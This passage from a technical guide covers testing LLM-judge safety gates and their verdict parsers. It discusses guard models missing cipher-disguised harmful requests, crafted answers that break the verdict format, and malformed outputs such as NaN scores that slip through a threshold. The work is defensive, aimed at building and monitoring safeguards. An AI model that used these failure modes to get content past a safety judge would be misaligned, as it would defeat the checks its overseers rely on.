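| Gemma-4, RedSage-Bench | 45.7% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | 85.9% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3.6, MMLU computer security | 57.0% | 80.0% |

These are among the largest gaps, and the median across the eight affected models was 2.8 points. Neither method is better in general, and for Qwen3.6 the better one changes from test to test. A team should therefore test its judge with the method it deploys.

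A request can fail if its token limit is too low. One of the tests that Berriche and colleagues examined allowed five tokens per answer, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The scoring program then searched the error messages for answer letters, found some by chance, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

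### A verdict read at the wrong position

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found out by accident why the probability check is necessary. They were studying why guard models miss harmful requests in disguised text, such as ciphers. A guard may fail to recognise the content, or it may recognise it and still return "safe". They tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and counted a prompt as blocked if the guard gave the unsafe label a higher probability than the safe one.

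The researchers first read the label probabilities at the start of each guard's answer. According to the appendix, Llama Guard 3 begins its answer with two line breaks, so neither label was likely to appear there. Comparing the two tiny probabilities produced a block rate of zero, although the published figures imply that the guard blocks about 98 of 100 harmful prompts and 23 of 100 harmless ones when the prompts are undisguised. The same mistake would occur with WildGuard, because its answer opens with the words "Harmful request:".

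A block rate of zero was plausible in this study because, on one kind of disguised text, WildGuard blocked none of 100 harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 3 blocked 85. The block rate alone can't distinguish a guard that misses everything from a program that reads the verdict from the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues therefore report the average combined probability of the two labels for every run. If it isn't close to one, they treat the run as a format failure.

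The average total probability of the labels is enough to reveal that the gate is reading the wrong token position, because that error affects every call. A live gate has to check each call separately. If the labels' total probability is 0.999 for 99 texts and 0.02 for one, the average is still 0.989, and an attacker may have written the one exception.

### Does a fixed format make the judge worse?

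A format that makes the verdict easy to read could also make it less accurate. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues found that strict formats tended to hurt models on reasoning tasks but could help on classification. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, did much better on a medical diagnosis test when it had to answer in JSON, possibly because the format limited the answers it could choose. A verdict on an email is a classification, but some verdicts take several steps of reasoning, so a strict format could help or hurt a gate's accuracy.

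Later studies separate the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it. Lee and colleagues tested ten models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles in four formats. For the six open models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a clear effect, 36 showed it without enforcement. When a format prevented the scoring program from finding an answer, the program tried other ways to find it, so most of the loss reflects worse answers.

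Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and the reasoning fixed and changed only the enforcement. On a word puzzle, it raised the accuracy of all six models in one comparison, by 2.8 to 5.8 points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports losses from enforcement for three models, including Qwen3-8B, which had gained 3 points in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison:

| Study | Effect of requesting the format | Effect of enforcing it |
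|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, six open models | −3.9 points on average | −1.6 points on average |
| Nguyen and colleagues, six open models, one task | held constant | +2.8 to +5.8 points |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B | between −5.7 and +3.4 points across the three models | −1.2 points |
| The same, gpt-oss-20b | see above | −4.4 points (noisy) |
| The same, Llama-3.1-8B | see above | −25.3 points |

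The loss of 25 points is too large to dismiss, but it concerns one model. An even worse early figure for Qwen3-8B turned out to come from cut-off reasoning rather than from the format. The studies also used different tasks and schemas, and a schema that leaves no room for reasoning can hurt performance for reasons that have little to do with blocking tokens. These results suggest that enforcement is often harmless and occasionally very harmful, and that developers can't tell which applies to their judge without testing it.

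Small models are most at risk. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that models with fewer than three billion parameters may need much of their capacity to follow the schema, and warns of "wrong answer, valid schema". Newer commercial models have largely overcome the problem. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better on average when the prompt asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano handled enforced JSON well, but enforced XML cut its mathematics score by 59 points.

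*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) comes closest to testing the decisions of a gate. It measured whether emotional stories changed eight models' decisions to approve or deny requests. The stories had little effect, and the difference between JSON and free text was only 0.2 points. The intervals extend about 3.5 points on either side, so a small effect is still possible, and the study didn't measure whether the decisions were right. The program extracted a decision from all 2,880 free-text answers but from only 96% of the JSON answers, so a fixed format isn't always easier to parse. However, the free-text parser tried several patterns and may have misread some answers.

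The choice of labels can also matter. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) copied the internal activity behind a model's favourable star rating into a run where the same model had to choose between fixed labels. In Qwen2.5-7B, this switched the answer to the positive label in at least 99% of cases on three tests, but in Llama-3.1-8B it did so in fewer than 5% of cases wherever the sample was large enough. Qwen seems to form a judgement and then translate it into the requested format. Llama's judgement may itself depend on the format, so error rates measured with star ratings might not hold when it answers SAFE or UNSAFE.

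Developers can avoid much of the possible loss in accuracy by letting the judge reason freely and constraining only the verdict. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a model recovered most of the lost accuracy when it first answered in ordinary prose and then put the answer into the required format in a second call. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a way to do this in a single call, using a special token that switches the constraint on after the reasoning and adding only 5 to 20 tokens. But if the constraint switches on too early, the software forces a verdict before the judge has finished reasoning. The probability check may catch this, because a judge that is still reasoning is likely to put most of its probability on words other than the labels.

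## Testing a verdict parser

A verdict parser is ordinary code, so a developer can test most of it without calling a model. Most of the tests below use this parser for one-word answers:

```python
VERDICTS = {"safe": "allow", "unsafe": "deny"}

def parse(answer):
    return VERDICTS.get(answer.strip().lower(), "unreadable")
```

### Fixed answers with expected decisions

The simplest test is a table of answers, each with a decision that a person has written next to it. The awkward strings used earlier to compare whole-answer equality with keyword searches are a good start:

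```python
CASES = [
    ("SAFE", "allow"),
    ("UNSAFE", "deny"),
    ("Not safe.", "unreadable"),
    ("SAFE or UNSAFE", "unreadable"),
    ("", "unreadable"),
]

def test_table():
    for answer, expected in CASES:
        assert parse(answer) == expected, answer
```

The developer should decide on the expected results before running the parser. If they are copied from its output, the tests will accept any mistakes the parser already makes.

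A table this short would have caught a bug described in an appendix to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026). The researchers used a judge to check whether small models kept to a correct answer when a user objected. Their parser looked for CORRECT first, so it read every INCORRECT as CORRECT. The first run produced 190 verdicts of CORRECT, none of INCORRECT, and 100% initial accuracy on trivia questions for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read some of the wrong answers. The repaired parser matches whole words and looks for INCORRECT first. It would still read "Not correct" as CORRECT, so the table needs a row for that too.

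The table should also include every example answer in the judge's prompt. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) prompted models to add a source marker to their answers, but its parser treated the marker as part of the answer. The parser scored 154 of 400 answers as correct when the prompt contained no hint and none of 400 when it contained a wrong hint, so the hint seemed to lower accuracy by 38.5 points. After the researchers deleted the marker, the same parser scored all 800 answers as correct.

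### Generated answers

A table of test cases covers only the answers somebody thought of. In a property-based test, the developer states a rule, and a program generates answers and looks for one that breaks it. For a gate, the main rule is that the parser must not return "allow" for any string outside the agreed list.

Purely random strings are a poor way to test this rule because they hardly ever contain a verdict word. Even a string of 100 random lowercase letters contains "safe" only about once in 4,700 tries. A parser that searches for "safe" would therefore pass a test of 100 such strings about 98% of the time. The generator should build its answers from pieces that could confuse a parser. This example uses Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests:

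```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

PIECES = ["SAFE", "safe", "UN", "not", "only if",
          "Verdict:", ".", "**", " ", "\n"]
answers = st.lists(st.sampled_from(PIECES), max_size=6).map("".join)

@given(answers)
def test_nothing_else_allows(answer):
    if answer.strip(" \n") not in {"SAFE", "safe"}:
        assert parse(answer) != "allow"
```

If the parser searches for "safe", the library soon finds a failing answer and shortens it to something like "SAFESAFE". Lists of up to six pieces, chosen from ten, give 1,111,111 combinations, so a developer could also test them all with a simple loop.

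The condition in the test should not call the parser's own clean-up code. If the parser and the test both used a function that deletes all punctuation, the test would accept "SAFE?" as a permitted answer and miss the fault.

Testing every possible input is also practical for a gate that looks up the probability of a single token, because a model has a fixed list of tokens. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports that a simple rule for recognising NO matched 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3, including " November". The mistake would have changed the study's main accuracy measure by at most about 0.001. The researchers still recorded the number of matching tokens for each model and added a regression test that fails if a later edit changes the rule.

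### Malformed answers

Fuzzing means feeding a program large amounts of damaged input to find crashes, endless loops and wrong results. A good way to start is to take real answers from the logs and cut them off at every position, repeat a field, insert invisible characters or delete a quotation mark.

Testing with cut-off answers finds a fault that the other methods can miss. Because `parse` doesn't check the stop reason, it allows "SAFE only if the attachment is removed" when the answer is cut off after "SAFE".

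Fuzzing would also find a gap in the `strict` function shown earlier for JSON answers. The function catches only TypeError and ValueError, but an answer made of 100,000 opening square brackets makes Python's JSON library raise RecursionError, so the function crashes. A judge stuck in a loop could produce a long run of brackets. The default in the code around the parser then determines what happens to the email.

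A parser that reads numeric scores also needs tests with malformed numbers. Python's JSON library accepts NaN ("not a number"), and a comparison such as "NaN is at least 0.7" is always false. A gate that blocks messages only when the risk score is at least 0.7 would therefore let through a message scored NaN. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of when to trust a judge's verdict, treats such values as invalid. It also rejects answers whose probabilities don't add up to one, within a tolerance of 0.025, and answers whose verdict isn't the label with the highest probability.

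### Damaging the parser on purpose

A parser may pass every test only because the tests are too easy. Mutation testing checks for this by making a small harmful change to the parser and rerunning the tests. At least one should then fail.

| Change to the parser | Answer that exposes it |
|---|---|
| replace equality with a substring search for "safe" | UNSAFE |
| replace equality with a whole-word search for "safe" | Not safe. |
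| return "allow" for unknown answers | (empty) |
| delete all punctuation before comparing | SAFE? |
| swap the two outcomes | SAFE |
| stop removing spaces | SAFE followed by a space |

The five-row table of cases catches four of these changes. The tests would still pass after the fourth and sixth changes because the table contains neither "SAFE?" nor SAFE followed by a space. The developer can then add rows for both cases.

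The first two changes deserve the most attention because a colleague might make them after complaints about false denials. A failing test stops the change before it reaches the live gate, and a comment in the test can explain why. General mutation testing tools make simpler changes, such as turning "equal" into "not equal", so the developer usually must write the search versions by hand.

Some changes to the parser don't affect its output. For example, the output is the same whether the parser removes spaces before or after converting the answer to lowercase, so swapping those steps can't make a test fail, and the developer can ignore that change.

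### Making the judge fail

The parser never runs if the call to the judge fails. Fault injection tests the surrounding code by replacing the judge with a stand-in that fails in a chosen way. The test sends a harmless email through the whole gate and checks that the gate holds the email and records the right cause.

| Injected fault | Mistake that the test can find |
|---|---|
| the call times out | the error path sends the email |
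| the call never returns | the gate has no time limit, and other emails wait behind this one |
| the reply is empty or has no text field | the program crashes or treats "no objection" as approval |
| the server returns an error, as a code or as text | the parser reads the error message as an answer |
| the text is "SAFE" and the stop reason is "length" | the gate accepts a cut-off answer |
| the reply arrives after the time limit | the program applies it to the next email |
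| every attempt fails for one particular email | the program retries forever or finally gives up and sends |

The three-outcome `gate` function shown earlier fails the test with the cut-off answer because it doesn't check the stop reason. Similar tests would expose the faults in the guardrail products discussed earlier, such as a fail-mode setting that no script reads.

A test should also check the recorded cause of a denial. In the original runs of *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, a network failure gave an answer a score of 0, as if the judge had rejected it. The researchers later added a strict mode that stops the run when this happens, and a recheck found a stored 0 that the judge now scored as 1. *JEV-as-a-Judge* records three causes of failure separately, so that problems at the provider are not mistaken for faults in the judge: the provider fails to generate an answer, the answer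 arrives but breaks the agreed format, or the connection fails.

Some faults last much longer than a single call. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 of 8,750 software tasks. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the first 15 failures occurred on only nine issues, and seven failures remained after up to ten more attempts. A gate should pass tests with an hour-long outage and a text that fails every time, as well as a single lost connection.

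### Two parsers on the same answers

Once a judge is in use, its logged answers are better test material than invented ones. The developer runs two different parsers on the same answers and reads every case where they disagree. One can be the live gate's strict parser and the other a tolerant one that never controls anything. Suppose that they process 10,000 answers with these invented results:

| Live parser | Tolerant parser | Answers | What to look for |
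|---|---|---|---|
| allow | allow | 9,300 | a sample only |
| deny | deny | 450 | a sample only |
| unreadable | allow | 230 | a harmless variant that the list could include |
| unreadable | deny | 17 | denials that the gate counts as faults |
| allow | deny | 3 | a possible false allow |

A person has to read 250 answers instead of 10,000. The last three are the most urgent. The 230 may all have the same cause, such as a full stop after SAFE.

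The second reader can also be a language model, if its reading isn't used to make the decision. The readings from the three models that Cichoń and Dmitruk used as second readers usually matched the verdict line, except for one modified version of gpt-oss-20b. Its verdict was "vulnerable" for both the flawed and the repaired function in 99% of pairs, but the second readings matched its verdict lines in only 63% to 66% of answers. The share of pairs scored as correct was 0.6% with the parser and 16% to 18% with the second readers. The parser had read the lines correctly, but the comparison showed that the explanations often supported the opposite verdict.

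Two parsers can also agree because they share a mistake. If both search for "safe", both allow "Not safe." A sample of the outputs they agree on is therefore worth reading too.

### Replaying old cases after a change

What to replay depends on what has changed. After an edit to the parser, the team should run the new version on all the stored answers, which can be done without running the model again and gives the same result every time. In *Steering Under Compression*, a study of compressed language models, Bhandari and Wade (2026) found a fault in their parser for mathematics answers and rescored their results with one corrected version, so that no comparison mixed scores from the old and new parsers.

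After a change of model or prompt, the old answers show only how the old judge wrote. The team has to send the stored emails to the new judge, parse its answers and compare them with the logged ones. Some verdicts will differ even if nothing has changed. When *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* repeated a set of stored judgements with randomness turned off, 99.69% came out the same. At that rate, about 31 of 10,000 verdicts would differ without any change to the model or prompt. If 40 differ after a prompt change, the new prompt may have had hardly any effect.

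*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares successive judges only on cases where the parser could read both answers. This separates a change in judgement from a change in format. A test of a gate needs to measure both, because the gate blocks any email for which it can't read the judge's answer. A new judge might agree with the old one on every readable answer and still be a bad replacement if 5% of its answers are unreadable.

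Yang and colleagues also describe a problem caused by missing logs. They let pairs of judges debate, and the final verdicts were up to 31.7 points more accurate than those from the first round. But their program counted an unreadable answer in the first round as a vote for response A, and when an answer in a later round was unreadable, it kept the previous verdict. It didn't store the raw answers or record which ones the parser could read. Some of the gain may therefore come from judges that wrote a readable verdict on the second try, and the researchers warn against crediting the gain to the debate.

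The logs can be out of date. *Auditing the Judge* recomputed every stored probability from the original data and found an old file that had passed all the automatic checks, which compared version numbers and settings but not the file's contents. A replay should store a fingerprint of each input and answer so a later run can confirm it uses the same ones.

### Why a simulated judge can't give the failure rate

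When a test uses a simulated judge, the developer writes the judge's answers. If ten of 1,000 answers are malformed, the parse-failure rate in the test is 1% only because the developer chose to include ten. Such tests show which answers the parser allows, but they can't measure the false-allow rate, which also depends on how often a real judge produces each answer.

That frequency can vary greatly for one judge. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) asked seven judges to apply rules to customer support conversations. For Claude Opus, the share of missing judgements depended on the task and the prompt:

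| Task | Judgements requested | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| borderline cases in English | 2,304 | 2.2% |
| borderline cases in Korean | 2,304 | 2.4% |
| translated dialogues, twelve judgements per call | 5,760 | 11.9% |
| borderline cases in Korean, verdict only | 1,152 | 34.2% |

The missing judgements may not all be format errors. Still, a team that measured only the second row would be badly surprised by the last row, where the judge also assessed borderline cases in Korean but had to give only a verdict. Another risk is that one failed call can lose many judgements, as in the third row, where 57 failed calls lost 684.

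How a team counts unreadable answers also changes the result. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a test of whether judges can spot mismatches in formal mathematics, accepts an answer only if the whole text is "aligned" or "misaligned". It includes unreadable answers in the total for accuracy but excludes them from other measures, including recall, the share of target cases that a judge finds. Suppose that a gate that denies by default receives 100 harmful emails, and its judge denies 60, allows 10 and gives unreadable answers for 30. The judge's accuracy is 60%, its recall on readable answers is 86%, and the gate stops 90% of the emails. All three figures are correct, so a report on a gate should also give the number of unreadable answers.

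### No unreadable answers in 72,620

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gave several models the same risky prompts many times, because a model that refuses once may comply on another try. GPT-4o mini judged each reply and had to return a JSON object with one of five labels. The study counted an unreadable judgement as a safety failure and gave it the lowest possible score, but all 72,620 judgements were readable. This is the largest run without an unreadable judgement among the studies discussed here.

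The zero applies to the judge and the study's lenient parser together. The parser could repair the format and, as a last resort, search the text for one of the labels. A parser that accepted only clean JSON might have rejected some of the same answers, but the published figures don't show how many.

A count of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. To find out how high it could be, let p be the chance that one answer is unreadable, and assume that the answers are independent. The chance of seeing no unreadable answers among n is:

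(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which the chance of a clean run is 5%. At any higher rate, the chance is smaller.

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 72,620 answers, it gives 3 ÷ 72,620, or about 0.004%, which is roughly one unreadable answer in 24,000.

| Answers without a failure | 95% upper bound |
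|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% |
| 72,620 | 0.004% |

The limit calculated earlier for an agent with 50 calls per task was one unreadable answer in 5,000. To show that a judge meets it, a team would need 15,000 readable answers in a row. If one of n answers is unreadable, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, one of GPT-5 mini's 8,750 answers was unreadable, which gives an observed rate of 0.011% and an upper bound of 0.054%.

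The rule's bound holds only for inputs like those in the test, so it doesn't cover another judge, longer messages or attacks. The 72,620 answers came from one judge, one prompt template and a fixed set of risk categories, and none of the judged texts was written to disrupt the format of the judge's answers.

The judge's answers are also unlikely to be independent. The main part of the study used only about 90 prompts, and the models answered each one up to 100 times at a single setting. If the prompt alone determined whether the judge's answer was readable, there would effectively be about 90 observations in the main part, and the bound would be 3 ÷ 90, or 3.3%. That assumption is extreme, since the judge saw many different replies to each prompt. The right bound is somewhere between 0.004% and 3.3%, and repeating the same prompts more times wouldn't lower it much.

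Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) state this limit in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. They gave judges two identical answers and counted how often a judge preferred one of them. In each of four tests, no judge did so in 102 cases, which gives an upper bound of 2.9% on the rate of such preferences. They say the bound holds only if the cases are independent and equally likely to go wrong, and they don't extend it to judges in everyday use.

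### Testing the judge

Every string in a parser test has a definite correct result, and the tests cost almost nothing, so the team can run them after every code change. Testing the judge requires texts with known correct verdicts, usually from people, and many paid model calls. These tests measure whether the judge reaches the right verdict, and a failure means the prompt or model needs improving. If a test runs the parser and the judge together and produces only one score, the team can't tell which of them to fix.

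The test program must not reveal the answer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* checks each request before sending it, to confirm that it contains neither the correct label nor the name of the model under assessment.

A test should score unusual inputs separately from ordinary ones. Usami and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of identical answers, for which the correct verdict was a tie. The model called a tie for all 40 pairs of ordinary texts, but it chose a winner in all 40 empty pairs and all 40 pairs that contained only spaces. The combined error rate of 67% obscures this difference. The 40 empty pairs also all produced the same prompt, so they are closer to one observation than to 40.

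### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool for testing judges, which the American research organisation RAND released in February 2026. The tool takes texts with known verdicts, has a language model rewrite them, and checks whether the judge still gives the expected verdict. People can accept, edit or reject each rewritten text before it goes to the judge.

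RAND's *Reliability Tests* lists the changes that should make no difference:

- extra blank lines between sentences or paragraphs
- extra spaces within sentences
- tabs or indentation at the start of lines
- a paraphrase with the same meaning
- a longer or a shorter version with the same facts

Another test reverses the meaning of the text while keeping its topic and tone, so the verdict should change. Without this test, a judge that approved everything would look perfectly stable. The tool can also send the same text several times.

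Dev and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. On HarmBench and FORTRESS, which test for harmful replies, the judges mostly had to answer yes or no. On PERSUADE, they had to score a student's essay from 1 to 6. The table gives the share of expected verdicts, averaged across the four judges.

| Change to the text | HarmBench | FORTRESS | PERSUADE |
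|---|---|---|---|
| none, same text repeated | 68% | 83% | 38% |
| blank lines | 62% | 73% | 35% |
| extra spaces | 55% | 83% | 53% |
| indentation | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| paraphrase | 72% | 58% | 60% |
| longer version | 77% | 65% | 43% |
| meaning reversed | 63% | 50% | not tested |

The researchers conclude that changes in layout generally disturb judges more than changes in wording, with FORTRESS as an exception. The first row weakens that conclusion, because on PERSUADE the judges gave the expected score for only 38% of unchanged texts, and adding blank lines lowered that by just three points, to 35%. The effect is clearer on HarmBench, where layout changes lowered the result by 7 to 18 points. The researchers selected only ten texts from each of these benchmarks, so a single text can shift a judge's result by about ten points. The study shows that layout is worth testing, but it can't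 be used to rank the four judges reliably.

The tool also edits records of agents at work, which are closer to what a gate for actions has to assess. Of 16 records that should have counted as violations, Claude Opus 4.5 missed five and each of the other judges missed two. Of 16 acceptable records, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged four and the others flagged one each. Opus had replaced Sonnet 4.5 in this test because Sonnet often returned scores that contradicted its written reasoning, and a parser would have accepted those scores.

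*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) points out that RAND's tool changes the judged text but not the judge's instructions. A team that edits its judge's prompt needs a separate test. *JudgeSense* (2026) rewords the prompt without changing its meaning and compares the verdicts. It records refusals and malformed answers separately, because a judge that refused every request would otherwise appear perfectly consistent, even though a gate using it would block every outgoing email.

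### Monitoring a gate in use

Test results can go out of date when providers replace models, colleagues edit prompts, or users send new kinds of messages. The gate should therefore record, for every call, the raw answer, the stop reason, the parser's result and the versions of the model, prompt and parser. Usami and colleagues treat a judge as the combination of its model, prompt, parser and serving software, so changing any of them creates a new judge with unknown error rates. The raw answers may quote private messages, so the company should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

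The parse-failure rate should be measured separately for each model version. Suppose a provider moves 5% of calls to a new version that gives unreadable answers 8% of the time, while the old version stays at 0.2%. The overall rate rises only to 0.6%, which few people would notice. Separate figures would show the problem before the provider moves the remaining calls.

An alarm limit has to allow for chance. At a normal rate of 0.2%, a block of 1,000 calls contains two unreadable answers on average, but some blocks will contain four or five. If the alarm goes off at eight, chance alone will trigger it about once in 900 blocks, or once every three months for a gate that checks 10,000 emails a day. If the rate rises to 2%, the alarm will go off within the first full block more than 99.9% of the time. In research, Ayyagari stopped a run if the rate exceeded 1%, and later 0.5%. Usami and colleagues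 also set a limit of 1%, and excluded one configuration that exceeded it even though it had picked the right answer in 98% of cases in one test. At a live gate, the alarm should alert someone who can restore the previous model or prompt.

A count of zero can also indicate a fault. Aamir and Bin Adil's bug showed up as 190 verdicts of CORRECT and none of INCORRECT, and a gate can check for the same pattern. If it normally denies 1% of emails, the chance of 1,000 in a row without a denial is 0.004%. The judge may have stopped returning negative verdicts, or the parser may have stopped recognising them. The parse-failure rate can stay at zero in both cases.

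People must still read some of the answers, because a verdict can be readable but wrong, which none of these counts would show. The stress-testing study with 72,620 judgements included a manual check of 100 random ones, and recommends a second sample from the borderline between two of its labels, where a mistake is most likely. For a gate, the reviewer should read the email and decide before seeing the judge's verdict, since knowing it makes agreement easier.

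Random samples are good at finding false denials but poor at finding false allows. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 daily emails should be denied and the gate wrongly sends five of them. Someone who reads 200 sent emails a day will find one of these about every ten days. Planted test emails give a faster answer. The team writes 300 messages that clearly contain invented personal data and passes them through the live gate. It marks them so that the mail system won't send them, and strips the mark from the text that the judge reads. If the gate denies all 300, the rule of three puts its false-allow rate below 1% for messages of that kind. The team should regularly write new test messages based on the mistakes that reviewers and customers have found since the last round.
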